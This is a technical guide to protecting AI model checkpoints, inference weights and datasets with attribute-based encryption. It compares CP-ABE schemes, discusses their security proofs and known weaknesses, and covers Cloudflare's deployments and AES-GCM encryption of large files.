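Two keys issued to the same person cannot be combined either. If the low-clearance evaluator gains high clearance, a separate key for "clearance: high" will not work with the old one. The authority has to issue a new key containing both attributes, unless it recorded the old t and can calculate the extra component.

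### A deployed system without this protection

In 2017, Cloudflare launched its first system for restricting which of its data centres could use customers' private keys. Ladd and colleagues, who built its CP-ABE replacement, write that the original scheme "was not collusion resistant". It combined two kinds of identity-based encryption, one that encrypts to a list of recipients and one that encrypts to everyone except those on a list.

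Sullivan's *Geo Key Manager* describes a system that split the key protecting a customer's private key into two halves. It encrypted one half for every site in the permitted regions and the other for every site except those the customer had excluded. In Sullivan's example, the customer permits the United States and the European Union but excludes Dallas and London, so London can decrypt the first half but not the second.

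Sullivan does not discuss pooling, but the design appears to allow it. A site in Singapore, for instance, would be outside the permitted regions but not on the exclusion list, so it could decrypt the second half of the key. London could decrypt the first half, and the two sites together would then have the whole key, because nothing tied either half to the site that decrypted it. Cloudflare ran all the sites, so in practice the danger was an intruder who controlled two of them.

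Even if a design is called CP-ABE, a laboratory should check that it resists collusion. Bethencourt and colleagues mention a scheme by Kapadia, Tsang and Smith that was called CP-ABE but did not resist collusion.

### What a security proof covers

The failed attempts above do not rule out a cleverer attack. Cryptographers deal with this by defining security as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the scheme. For CP-ABE, the game goes as follows:

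1. The challenger runs Setup and gives the attacker the public parameters.
2. The attacker asks for attribute keys for any sets of attributes they like.
3. The attacker chooses a policy that none of those sets satisfies, and two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one of the messages at random and encrypts it under the policy.
4. The attacker can ask for more keys, as long as none of them satisfies the policy.
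5. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

Random guessing succeeds half the time. The attacker's advantage is the difference between their success rate and one half, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage.

This definition includes collusion resistance because one attacker collects all the keys. For the checkpoint's policy, the attacker could ask for the low-clearance evaluator's key, the engineer's key and thousands more. If combining them revealed anything useful about the message, the attacker could guess correctly more than half the time.

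The proof for a pairing-based scheme shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For Waters's scheme, that problem is the decisional q-parallel bilinear Diffie-Hellman exponent problem, where q must be at least as large as both the number of rows and the number of columns in the policy's matrix. The checkpoint's matrix has three rows and two columns, so q = 3 is enough, but a longer policy relies on the assumption that the problem is hard for a larger q.

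### Selective and full security

In the game above, the attacker chooses the policy after seeing the public parameters and some of the keys. A scheme that withstands this attacker has full, or adaptive, security. Selective security is weaker, because the attacker must choose the policy before seeing anything.

The full version is closer to a real attack, because someone who has stolen several keys can look through the laboratory's storage and choose the most promising checkpoint. A selective proof does not directly cover that choice, although this does not mean that anyone knows of an attack.

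Waters's proof is selective. Green and colleagues note that an adaptive proof is straightforward in the generic group model, which Bethencourt and colleagues used for their 2007 scheme. This model assumes that an attacker can multiply and pair group elements but cannot exploit how a computer represents them. Proofs in this model don't cover attacks that do, and Bethencourt and colleagues list their reliance on it as a limitation. Cloudflare's current scheme has a proof of full security without the generic group model, though the proof treats the scheme's hash functions as ideal random functions.

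### Chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext security

The game above tests security against chosen-plaintext attacks. The attacker can encrypt anything they like, since encryption is public, but nobody decrypts anything for them. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also submit any ciphertext except the one they are trying to break and see it decrypted.

The basic scheme does not meet the stronger standard of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Its ciphertext contains C = m · e(g, g)^(αs), so an attacker can multiply C by a known element n and submit the altered ciphertext for decryption. The result is m · n, which the attacker divides by n to recover the message m.

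A laboratory could create a similar vulnerability by accident, for example if an evaluation service has an attribute key and automatically decrypts any header placed in a shared folder. An attacker who can write to the folder could submit altered headers and study the output or logs. In some encryption schemes, even an error message showing whether decryption succeeded gives the attacker useful information.

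*Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (Cloudflare, 2023) notes that most schemes are published in a form that resists only chosen-plaintext attacks, and that engineers must apply a standard conversion to get the stronger protection. Cloudflare's own system uses the Boneh-Katz transform. As Ladd and colleagues describe it, the encrypting software picks a random value and encrypts it along with the message. It derives a secret key from this value and uses the key to calculate an authentication tag over the ciphertext. It also derives a public fingerprint of the value and adds it to the policy as an extra AND condition. Every attribute key contains a component that can satisfy this condition, so the condition does not change who has access. The reader's software recovers the random value, checks the fingerprint and the tag, and returns an error if either is wrong.

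Green and colleagues use a different method, based on work by Fujisaki and Okamoto. The encryption software calculates s by hashing the message together with a random value instead of picking s at random. After decrypting, the reader's software recalculates s and rejects the ciphertext if the parts it checks do not match.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The game never gives the attacker a key that satisfies the policy, so the proof places no limits on what a qualified holder can do. The high-clearance evaluator could give an outsider any of the following:

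| What the evaluator shares | Typical size | What the outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute key | Hundreds of bytes | Every file whose policy the key satisfies, including later files until the laboratory changes its keys |
| Data key | 32 bytes | This checkpoint, from any copy encrypted with that data key |
| Decrypted checkpoint | Up to terabytes | This checkpoint, without any key |

The data key is short enough to write on a piece of paper. It is the same for everyone who opens the checkpoint, so a leaked copy does not reveal who leaked it.

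A leaked attribute key may not be traceable to whoever leaked it. The scheme by Bethencourt and colleagues includes an algorithm called Delegate, which lets a holder make a new key for some or all of their attributes without contacting the authority. This has legitimate uses, such as giving an automated job only the attributes it needs. But the new key is equivalent to one issued directly by the authority, so nothing in it shows who made it.

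Holders can also re-randomize their keys in Waters's scheme using public values. They pick a random number d and multiply K by g^(ad), L by g^d, and each attribute component by H(x)^d. The result is a valid key with t + d in place of t. Even if the authority had recorded every t, it could not match the new key to the old one. A holder can also leave out any attribute that would identify them, such as a staff number.

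Collusion resistance applies to each ciphertext separately. It does not stop people from combining files they are each allowed to decrypt. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses CP-ABE to give different users access to different abilities of a language model. It claims collusion resistance against users who combine their keys to unlock unauthorised tasks, but excludes collusion among users authorised for all the tasks, which it attributes to weaknesses in the access policy. Similarly, if a laboratory encrypts two halves of a checkpoint under different policies, a person who can open one half can share it with a person who can open the other.

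The guarantee also covers only secrecy, not where a file came from. Anyone with the public parameters can encrypt a file under the checkpoint's policy, so an intruder who can write to storage could replace the checkpoint with a tampered model, and the evaluator's key would decrypt it normally. Chosen-ciphertext security does not prevent this, because the replacement is a valid new ciphertext. The laboratory would need to sign its checkpoints so that evaluators can check who produced them.

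## Choosing a scheme and a library

Waters's scheme is one of many. Venema, Alpár and Hoepman (2022) analysed more than fifty pairing-based schemes in *Systematizing core properties of pairing-based attribute-based encryption* and concluded that a single scheme can now offer most of the properties an organisation would want with acceptable overhead.

Five schemes are enough to show the main trade-offs. The 2007 scheme by Bethencourt and colleagues and Waters's 2011 scheme are already familiar. The other three are FAME, which Agrawal and Chase published in 2017; TKN20, which Cloudflare uses and which is named after Tomida, Kawahara and Nishimaki; and the scheme Riepel and Wee (2023) proposed in *FABEO*.

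### What the policies need

The checkpoint's policy uses only AND and OR, which all five schemes support. A laboratory that also wants NOT has fewer options and would probably choose TKN20 from these five.

New attributes are a more common problem. A "large universe" scheme accepts any string as an attribute, whereas a "small universe" scheme fixes the list at setup. If the laboratory starts a ninth project under a small-universe scheme, it may have to replace the public parameters before it can use "project: 9". The version of Waters's scheme that Riepel and Wee tested has this restriction, but the version described earlier avoids it by hashing attributes. Some schemes also limit the length of a policy or the number of attributes in a key, and a laboratory cannot easily predict years ahead what it will need for either.

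FAME allows each attribute to appear only once in a policy. The checkpoint's policy meets this condition, but "any two of A, B and C" does not when written with AND and OR. Even the compact version, (A AND B) OR (C AND (A OR B)), uses A and B twice each. The usual workaround is to put several copies of every attribute in each key, so allowing two uses roughly doubles the key's size.

Ladd and colleagues chose TKN20 because it was the only fully described scheme they knew of that met all their requirements. It supports AND, OR and NOT, accepts any string as an attribute, sets no limit on policy length, lets attributes repeat, and has a proof of full security under standard assumptions.

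### Five schemes compared

The previous section took both inputs to a pairing from the same group. Modern implementations take one input from each of two groups, G1 and G2. Elements of G2 are two to three times as large as those of G1 and slower to compute with, so efficient schemes put as much as possible in G1.

The table uses Riepel and Wee's figures, where m is the number of attributes in the key, n is the number of rows in the policy's matrix, and i is the number of rows the reader uses. The figures apply when no attribute repeats, and they exclude the policy text and the encrypted data key.

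| Scheme | Attribute key | Key header | Pairings to decrypt | Security proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethencourt and colleagues, 2007 | m + 1 in G1, m in G2 | n in G1, n + 1 in G2 | 2i + 1 | Full, generic group model |
| Waters, 2011 | m + 1 in G1, 1 in G2 | n in G1, n + 1 in G2 | i + 2 | Selective |
| FAME, 2017 | 3m + 3 in G1, 3 in G2 | 3n in G1, 3 in G2 | 6 | Full, standard assumption |
| TKN20 | About the same as FAME | About the same as FAME | About 6 | Full, standard assumption |
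| FABEO | m + 1 in G1, 1 in G2 | n in G1, 2 in G2 | 3 | Full, generic group model |

The entries for TKN20 are based on Riepel and Wee's remark that the scheme is essentially the same as FAME when attributes do not repeat. Repeated attributes add pairings, and each NOT adds an element to the header.

On BLS12-381, the elliptic curve that Cloudflare uses, a compressed element takes 48 bytes in G1 and 96 in G2. The header for the checkpoint's three-row policy would take 336 bytes with FABEO, 528 with either of the two oldest schemes, and 720 with FAME. These differences are negligible compared with a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes.

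The high-clearance evaluator uses two rows, so decryption takes five pairings in the 2007 scheme, four in Waters's, six in FAME and three in FABEO. FAME's advantage over the older schemes appears only with longer policies. Riepel and Wee used an ordinary laptop to time policies that joined up to 100 attributes with AND. At 100 attributes, decryption took 16 milliseconds with FABEO, 32 with FAME and almost 500 with Waters's scheme. One pairing took 3.8 milliseconds, so the 102 pairings in Waters's scheme account for most of its decryption time.

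FABEO needs fewer pairings than Waters's scheme because it reuses a random number. In Waters's scheme, each row needs two pairings, one of Cᵢ with L and one of Dᵢ with the key component for that row's attribute. L is the same for every row, so the software can multiply the Cᵢ together and pair the product with L once. It cannot combine the pairings that involve the Dᵢ, because each Dᵢ contains a different random number rᵢ. FABEO uses the same random number in every row, so the software can combine these pairings too.

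If an attribute appears twice, its second row needs a new random number. Otherwise both rows would contain the same masking factor, and anyone, even without the attribute, could remove it by dividing one row by the other. Each further use of an attribute therefore adds a pairing.

The saving carries over to schemes built on FABEO. *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends FABEO to support revocation and needs only three pairings, compared with six for a similar extension of FAME. *FABESA* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a newer design that aims to combine speed with a proof under a standard assumption.

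### What a stronger proof costs

FAME and TKN20 are larger because their security proofs avoid the generic group model by using a technique that replaces single elements with sets of three. Riepel and Wee argue that avoiding the model is not worth the extra size in practice, because the known attacks on pairing curves either solve the discrete logarithm problem, which would break all five schemes, or are already covered by the model. They add that phishing or exploiting a weak password is much easier than an attack outside the model.

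This argument favours their own scheme and covers only known attacks. A proof under a standard assumption also rules out undiscovered attacks, unless they break the assumption itself.

The proofs also differ in how tightly they limit the attacker's chance of success. FABEO's limit is roughly t²/p, where t is the amount of computation and p is the size of the group. For FAME, the limit is multiplied by the number of keys the attacker has obtained and the number of ciphertexts under attack. With 250 keys and 1,000 ciphertexts (the key headers), that factor is 250,000, or about 2¹⁸, so on a curve chosen for 128-bit security, FAME's proof would guarantee about 110 bits.

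That is still far beyond any practical attack. Riepel and Wee obtain a much lower figure for FAME, 48 bits, but only by assuming about a trillion keys and a trillion ciphertexts. They say that TKN20's proof has a larger loss than FAME's. In both cases, the loss means only that the proof does not rule out a better attack, not that anyone knows of one.

### What the operations cost

Ladd and colleagues measured Cloudflare's implementation of TKN20 on an Apple M1 computer, using keys with 50 attributes and policies with 50 conditions. They call this an extreme worst case, because most of Cloudflare's policies are much shorter. The table compares TKN20 with X25519, a standard public-key method that encrypts to one recipient at a time.

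| Measurement | TKN20 | X25519 | What makes the TKN20 figure grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a key | 701 ms | 0.061 ms | Attributes in the key |
| Encrypting | 364 ms | 0.096 ms | Conditions in the policy |
| Decrypting | 30.1 ms | 0.046 ms | Mainly repeated labels, and to a lesser extent the conditions used |
| Size of a secret key | 23,546 bytes | 32 bytes | Attributes in the key |
| Size added to the message | 19,475 bytes | 48 bytes | Conditions in the policy |

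Key generation creates a component for every attribute, and encryption creates at least one for every condition. Decryption is faster because the software can combine most of the work before it calculates any pairings. The number of bytes added does not depend on the size of the message.

TKN20 takes about 650 times as long as X25519 to decrypt, but an evaluator who waits minutes for a large checkpoint to download will not notice another 30 milliseconds. Encrypting the headers for 1,000 checkpoints would take about six minutes in total, spread over the training run, and generating keys for 250 people and machines would take about three minutes.

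The size comparison also changes with many recipients. With X25519, each recipient needs a copy of the 32-byte data key plus 48 bytes of overhead. For 250 recipients that is 20,000 bytes, about the size of one TKN20 header with 50 conditions. A TKN20 header with three conditions would be a small fraction of that size.

Speed matters more to Cloudflare, because website visitors wait while its servers decrypt. It therefore uses TKN20 to protect one X25519 private key for each policy, encrypts customers' keys with the matching public key, and keeps the decrypted private key in memory. Venema's *ABE in ABE* notes that cloud services need fast decryption, small connected devices need small ciphertexts and fast encryption, and encrypted email needs fast key generation. A laboratory protecting checkpoints needs none of these urgently, so it can choose a slower scheme with better code or a stronger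 security proof.

### Schemes that turned out to be broken

Attribute-based schemes are easy to get wrong. *ACABELLA*, by de la Piedra, Venema and Alpár, reports that researchers often design a new scheme for a particular application, and that several of these have proved insecure. Venema and Alpár had earlier developed a systematic way to find attacks on these schemes, by looking for combinations of key and ciphertext components that cancel the random numbers protecting them.

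The most serious result is a master-key attack, in which the attacker extracts the authority's secret from ordinary attribute keys and can then decrypt everything. In Waters's scheme, the number *a* guards against this. A decryption attack is more limited, letting people open a particular ciphertext even though none of their keys satisfies its policy.

Some flaws appear only when people combine keys. In 2017, Ambrona, Barthe, Gay and Wee published a framework with a tool that checks schemes automatically. They claimed to prove that a scheme secure against an attacker with one key was also secure against an attacker with many. Riepel and Wee found a mistake in the proof, so the tool had never established collusion resistance. De la Piedra and colleagues then used several keys to break one of the schemes proposed in the 2017 paper, although it was secure against an attacker with only one.

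Other designs fail because someone knows a number that the security proof assumes is secret. The risk is greater when several authorities issue keys, because a dishonest authority knows the random numbers it chose.

Ladd and colleagues warn especially about schemes that don't use pairings, the operation that lets key holders use the numbers in their keys without seeing them.

A laboratory should reject a scheme if any of these is true:

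- The paper has no security proof, or its proof considers only one key at a time.
- The design adds a feature, such as revocation or hidden policies, to a proven scheme without proving the new version secure.
- It claims to provide CP-ABE with ordinary elliptic curves and no pairings.
- The description leaves out steps or parameters that a programmer would have to invent.
- Nobody except its designers has examined it.
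- Somebody has published an attack, and the only response is a repair without a new proof.

ACABELLA can help with the first two. It takes the algebraic form of a pairing-based scheme and looks for a proof that the scheme is secure against users who combine their keys. If it finds a proof, a person can check it with linear algebra. If not, it searches for an attack. This usually takes seconds, and there is a web version. ACABELLA analyzes the scheme, not the code that implements it, so it cannot detect software mistakes.

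### Choosing a library

Ladd and colleagues found it hard to turn a published scheme into working software. The papers gave little guidance on parameters, and their notation sometimes hid substantial calculations. Building all of Portunus took a small team several person-years. A laboratory without specialist cryptographers should therefore use an existing library, even if it lacks the scheme that looks best in a comparison table.

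CIRCL, Cloudflare's open-source Go library, includes the TKN20 code that Ladd and colleagues describe. The code has built-in protection against chosen-ciphertext attacks and uses the BLS12-381 curve. A verification tool generated part of the arithmetic code and proved it correct. The library checks that the points it receives belong to the right group, which blocks some attacks that use malformed ciphertexts. Cloudflare has run the scheme across its network, so the code has had far more use than most research software.

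Charm is a Python framework for trying out cryptographic schemes. Riepel and Wee used it to implement all the schemes they tested, and published their code. Their setup used Python 2.7, which has had no official support since 2020, and a pairing library that did not support the BLS12-381 curve. They ran their tests on MNT224 instead. The timings allow a fair comparison of the schemes, but the setup is unsuitable for protecting valuable files.

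OpenABE, written in C++, and rabe, written in Rust, may suit a laboratory that already uses those languages. With any of the four libraries, the laboratory should look up the latest release and the latest security fix when it decides, and find out who would repair a newly discovered flaw. It should also check which curve the library uses, because a scheme's name does not identify the curve, and better algorithms for discrete logarithms have made some older pairing curves unsuitable.

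A laboratory may need to open a checkpoint years after saving it, when a newer version of the library might use a different file format. The laboratory should keep the source code of the version that encrypted each file, along with a small encrypted test file, and check after every upgrade that the test file still opens.

CIRCL's TKN20 is the better starting point for the checkpoint's policy, although FABEO is the most efficient of the five schemes on paper and the policy does not need TKN20's support for NOT. FABEO would save the laboratory only milliseconds, and the laboratory would have to write or adopt code that is much less mature than CIRCL's.

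### Why quantum computers matter for stored weights

All five schemes would fail against a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm would let it solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. In Waters's scheme, the public parameters include e(g, g)^α. An attacker who computed α from this value could reconstruct the master secret key and decrypt every file encrypted under those parameters. X25519 is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm.

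An attacker can copy an encrypted checkpoint and its header today and keep them until a suitable quantum computer exists. Issuing new keys or changing schemes later protects new files but not the stolen copy. The header is the weak point, because the symmetric encryption of the checkpoint itself should survive. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key still requires about 2¹²⁸ steps.

How much this matters depends on how long the file must stay secret. An intermediate checkpoint may lose most of its commercial value within a few years, as better models replace it. A dataset of medical records stays sensitive for decades, and a model with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities might too.

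A laboratory can reduce the risk by deriving the data key from two random values. It encrypts one with CP-ABE and the other with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology standardised in 2024. Everyone who might be allowed to open any checkpoint receives the same ML-KEM private key. An outside thief would then have to break both methods. The arrangement protects less against insiders, because an engineer with the shared key and access to a quantum computer could break the CP-ABE part and get around the policy.

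### Quantum-resistant alternatives

The main candidates for quantum-resistant CP-ABE use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as solving systems of linear equations with small random errors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, even on a quantum computer.

Quantum-resistant schemes are not yet a practical replacement for pairing-based ones. Venema and colleagues left them out of their 2022 survey because they were less established and less efficient. Ladd and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear which quantum-resistant scheme would offer the speed, simplicity and range of policies that Cloudflare needed. In 2025, Li and colleagues called lattice schemes with revocation considerably less practical and efficient than those based on elliptic curves.

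In 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published the specification TS 104 015, which is based on a scheme called Covercrypt. Covercrypt gives each combination of attributes its own key pair and encrypts separately for each combination that may have access. It is fast because it does not use pairings or build the policy into the mathematics. It also combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both.

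Suppose the laboratory has three roles (evaluator, engineer and custodian) and two clearance levels, which makes six combinations. The checkpoint's policy admits evaluators with high clearance and custodians with either level, so three of the six. In the simplest arrangement, the header would contain the data key encrypted three times, once for each admitted combination.

The low-clearance evaluator and the high-clearance engineer still cannot combine their keys, because neither has the key for "evaluator with high clearance" and they cannot derive it from their own keys. This protection comes from listing the combinations in advance, whereas a CP-ABE scheme ties each person's attributes together with a personal random number. People with the same combination share its secret, so removing one of them means replacing that secret for the rest.

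Covercrypt also restricts how policies can be written. The laboratory has to organise its attributes into a fixed set of categories, and each new category multiplies the number of combinations. The scheme suits an organisation with a few departments and clearance levels, but not one that needs dozens of independent attributes or long formulas. These limits may be acceptable in exchange for quantum resistance if a laboratory's policies are as simple as the checkpoint's.

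### Standards

ETSI has done the most to standardize attribute-based encryption. Besides TS 104 015, it published two specifications in 2018, TS 103 458 and TS 103 532, which cover the more general kind of scheme but do not address attacks by quantum computers.

NIST has shown interest in attribute-based encryption but has not approved a scheme. Hu's report, the first version of which NIST replaced with an update in December 2023, is an overview of the field and contains no recommended scheme or parameters. A laboratory that must use NIST-approved encryption, for example under a government contract, therefore cannot meet that requirement with CP-ABE alone.

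The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has focused mainly on the underlying components. RFC 9380, published in August 2023, describes how to hash a string to a point on an elliptic curve, and CIRCL uses this method to hash attributes. Ladd and colleagues reported the same year that standardisation work was still under way, and that the lack of a standard made it harder to persuade decision-makers to accept pairing-based cryptography.

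Without a common standard, two libraries that both offer TKN20 may not be able to read each other's files. If a laboratory wants an outside testing company to open its checkpoints, the two need to agree on the library, version, curve and attribute names before encrypting anything.

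## Encrypting a whole checkpoint or dataset

CP-ABE encrypts only the 32-byte data key, so the laboratory needs a second method to encrypt the weights. The usual choice is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with a check for tampering. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) sets out the US standard for it.

To encrypt with AES-GCM, the software supplies a key, the data and a nonce, a number it must never reuse with the same key. It can also supply associated data, which stays readable but can't be changed without detection. AES-GCM returns a tag, usually 16 bytes long, and a ciphertext the same length as the original data. When decrypting, the software recalculates the tag and returns an error instead of the data if the two tags differ.

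### The procedure

For the checkpoint in the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw a new 32-byte data key from the operating system's secure random number generator.
2. Split the checkpoint into numbered chunks and encrypt each one with AES-GCM. Use the chunk's number as the nonce, and put the checkpoint's name and the total number of chunks in the associated data.
3. Encrypt the data key with CP-ABE under (role: evaluator AND clearance: high) OR role: custodian. The result is the key header. Erase the data key from memory.
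4. Write a manifest, a small file that lists the checkpoint's name and training step, the policy, the algorithms, a hash of the key header and a hash of every encrypted chunk. Sign the manifest.
5. Store the chunks, the key header and the manifest together.
6. Test the stored copy with one attribute key that should open it and one that should not. Then delete any unencrypted copy.

The software needs a new data key for every attempt to save, even if the last one failed halfway. AES-GCM encrypts by flipping bits of the data according to a pseudorandom stream that depends only on the key and the nonce. If a job restarts with the old data key and nonces but slightly different weights, it reuses the same streams, and anyone who has both encrypted versions can see which bits changed. Dworkin warns that a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge data.

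The total in the associated data prevents truncation. Without it, someone with write access to the storage could cut off the last few chunks, and the remaining chunks would still pass their checks.

The signed manifest protects against tampering by anyone who knows the data key, including everyone who has opened the checkpoint. The high-clearance evaluator could use public information to encrypt the same data key under a wider policy, then replace the original header. The evaluator could also change the weights without changing the tags, because tags don't protect against someone who has the key. The hashes in the manifest would reveal both changes.

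*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a file format for encrypted language models, takes a similar approach. Each tensor (a block of weights) has its own data key, and a signed header contains the policy, the encrypted data keys and the tags. The header has no hash of the encrypted weights, however, so an insider with a tensor's data key could alter the weights and then adjust 16 bytes elsewhere in the tensor to keep the tag the same.

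An intruder could replace a checkpoint with an older one and its genuine manifest, and the signature would still be valid. The reader's software should therefore check that the name and training step match the ones it requested.

The laboratory could run the test with the keys of the high-clearance and low-clearance evaluators. The high-clearance key should decrypt the chunks as well as the header. The low-clearance key should fail, but it might fail for an unrelated reason, such as an incompatible library version, so the tester should first check that it opens a small file encrypted under "role: evaluator". These tests need a separate, well-protected machine, because the machine that saved the checkpoint has no attribute key.

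### A 1 TB checkpoint

With one nonce of the recommended length, AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, just under 64 GiB. It numbers 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, uses one counter value for the tag and leaves another unused, so 2³² − 2 blocks remain for data. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, reported that an internet standard set this limit one byte too high.

A 1 TB checkpoint (10¹² bytes) therefore needs at least 15 chunks. A 1 TiB checkpoint (2⁴⁰ bytes) needs at least 17, because 16 full chunks fall 512 bytes short.

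Much smaller chunks are more practical because the reader's software should not use any part of a chunk until it has checked the tag, and few programs can conveniently hold 64 GiB until then. Splitting the checkpoint into 64 MiB chunks produces 14,902 chunks, whose tags and 32-byte hashes add about 715 kB.

Zhu and colleagues measured AES-GCM with a 256-bit key on a server. Encrypting a tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.046 seconds and decrypting it took 0.055 seconds, or roughly 6.9 GB and 5.7 GB per second. The table uses those speeds to estimate times for 1 TB and adds the benchmarks for TKN20 with a 50-condition policy. The two sets of measurements are from different computers, so the comparison is approximate.

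| Operation | AES-GCM on the checkpoint | CP-ABE on the data key | CP-ABE as a share of AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting | 146 seconds | 0.36 seconds | 0.25% |
| Decrypting | 176 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.02% |

Even with 50 conditions, the key header takes up only about 19.5 kB, or 0.000002% of the 1 TB checkpoint. Transferring the checkpoint at 10 gigabits per second takes over 13 minutes, longer than either kind of encryption.

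Inefficient software can add far more time than encryption itself. Zhu and colleagues' library took 150 seconds to save a model with 32 billion parameters encrypted and 77 seconds to save it unencrypted. For a single tensor, copying data in memory accounted for 78% of the extra time and encryption for 22%. The copies also raised peak memory use by about half. A laboratory should therefore time its whole saving process before attributing a delay to encryption.

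Encrypting a lot of data under one key slightly weakens AES-GCM's guarantee. Günther (2025), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, gives an upper bound on an attacker's chance of distinguishing the ciphertext from random data:

(s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Here s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of encryptions, in this case the number of chunks. For 1 TB, s is 62.5 billion and the bound is about 2⁻⁵⁷. The target in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, is less than 2⁻⁶⁰. Missing that target would put the weights at little risk, but the laboratory can easily meet it by deriving a separate key for each chunk from the data key. With 64 MiB chunks, multiplying the bound for one chunk by the number of chunks then gives about 2⁻⁷¹. AWS's key management service similarly uses a keyed hash to derive a new key for every encryption.

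NIST is revising the standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the next version will drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposes a variant with blocks twice as large. Full 128-bit tags comply with both the current and next versions. Recording the algorithm in the manifest lets later software recognise old files.

### Cloudflare's policy keys

Cloudflare's Portunus is the best documented large deployment of CP-ABE. It adds a layer, which Ladd and colleagues call a policy key, between the data and the policy.

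A website proves its identity to a visitor's browser by signing a message with a private key. Cloudflare answers visitors on behalf of its customers, so its machines need to use these private keys, and some customers restrict where they may do so. The policy key is an X25519 key pair, one for each policy, that sits between the customers' private keys and CP-ABE:

| Item | What protects it | Where it is |
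|---|---|---|
| Customer's private key | Public half of the policy key | Every machine |
| Private half of the policy key | CP-ABE, under the customer's policy | Every machine |
| Attribute key | Security of the machine that holds it | One machine |

When a visitor connects, the machine looks up the customer's encrypted key and the matching policy key. If the machine's attributes satisfy the policy, it decrypts the policy key, keeps it in memory for later visitors, and uses it to decrypt the customer's key. Otherwise, it forwards the request to the nearest data centre that qualifies. A machine there produces the signature and sends it back without revealing the private key.

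In a sample week of December 2022, Ladd and colleagues observed a combined total of about 100,000 requests a second across Portunus and its predecessor. Machines handled about 80% of them locally and forwarded the rest. The local share is high because customers usually choose the regions where most of their visitors are. In the abstract, Ladd and colleagues claim millions of requests a second for Portunus, but their evaluation contains no measurement that supports this.

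Caching makes this traffic manageable. Most local requests needed only an X25519 decryption, because the policy key was already in memory. For forwarded requests, network delay mattered much more than cryptography.

Policy keys also save storage, which is scarce because every machine holds a copy of the whole database. If 100,000 customers share 500 policies, a separate 19,475-byte CP-ABE ciphertext for each customer would add almost 2 GB to every machine. With policy keys, Cloudflare needs only 500 CP-ABE ciphertexts, and the total overhead falls to about 15 MB.

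Anyone who steals a policy key can decrypt every customer's key under that policy, including keys that customers upload later, until Cloudflare creates a new policy key.

### How large model files differ

A laboratory gains little from policy keys when it protects large checkpoints. Caching one would save 30 milliseconds on a file that takes three minutes to decrypt. If 1,000 checkpoints shared a policy key, stealing it would expose all of them, whereas a stolen data key exposes only one. The laboratory should encrypt each checkpoint's data key directly with CP-ABE.

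Unlike a website visitor, an evaluator can also schedule a download and repeat it if something fails. This gives the laboratory time for stricter checks, such as verifying every hash before the weights are loaded onto an accelerator.

Forwarding is more relevant than caching to a laboratory. Cloudflare's unauthorised machines pass on the request and receive only the signature. Similarly, a researcher without a suitable attribute key could send prompts to a machine that is allowed to load the model and receive only its outputs. This works for many evaluations, but not for those that need to examine or modify the weights.

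### Training checkpoints

With CP-ABE, a training job can encrypt each checkpoint without storing any long-term decryption key, even if it saves one every hour for months. MindSpore's *Model Encryption Protection* describes the more common arrangement. Users of MindSpore, a framework for training models, give the training job a symmetric key to encrypt each checkpoint. The same key decrypts them, so an intruder who takes it from the training machine can open every checkpoint saved with it.

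With CP-ABE, the job needs only the public parameters and a signing key, so an intruder could copy the weights in memory but could not decrypt earlier checkpoints in storage.

If training crashes, the job has to load its last checkpoint to continue, but the policy admits only high-clearance evaluators and custodians. The laboratory could ask a custodian to restore the file, but a large run may crash when no custodian is available. It could instead add "OR (role: trainer AND run: 7)" to the policy and give a matching attribute key to a separate recovery service, which would decrypt the checkpoint only when the job restarts. It could also keep the latest checkpoint unencrypted on the training machines and encrypt only the copies that go to shared storage, which is faster but leaves one readable copy on disk.

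In large training runs, each machine usually saves its own part of the checkpoint. If 64 machines share 1 TB equally, each can encrypt its part in just over two seconds. The simplest approach is for each machine to draw its own data key and create its own key header. The machines then don't have to coordinate their nonces, and the 64 headers total only about 1.2 MB even with 50-condition policies. One manifest should list all 64 parts so that nobody can mix parts from different training steps.

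### Final weights

Inference servers, which run the finished model for users, load the weights at startup and may then run for weeks. They need their own policy, such as "role: inference server AND model: A", because the checkpoint's policy describes the people who test and maintain the model. A narrow attribute like "model: A" limits the damage if someone steals a server's attribute key.

Encrypting a model makes it slower to load but has little effect on how fast it runs afterwards. Zhu and colleagues loaded their 32-billion-parameter model (about 65 GB) into vLLM, a widely used inference program. Loading took 8 seconds without encryption and 112 seconds with it, while text generation speed stayed within 3% of the unencrypted speed. At the same rate, a 1 TB model would take nearly half an hour to load, which could be a problem if the laboratory needs to add servers quickly during a surge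 in demand.

Better software could recover most of that time. Decrypting the 300 MiB tensor took only 14% of the loading time, while copying the data and converting it for Python took most of the rest. Several machines that share a model can also divide the work, and if the chunks follow tensor boundaries, each machine can decrypt only the tensors it will use. *CryptoTensors* supports this by leaving the tensors' names, sizes and positions readable, which also reveals the model's architecture to anyone who finds the file.

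The signature check matters most for these weights, since a tampered model would go straight to users. The server should not start if the check fails, and it should not fall back to an unencrypted copy.

### Datasets

A dataset often combines material with different restrictions. A laboratory might let every researcher read its web text, but limit licensed books to one project and medical records to people with specific training. It should split the dataset by access rule and give each subset its own data key, key header and policy. A researcher who needs all three subsets must have an attribute key that satisfies all three policies.

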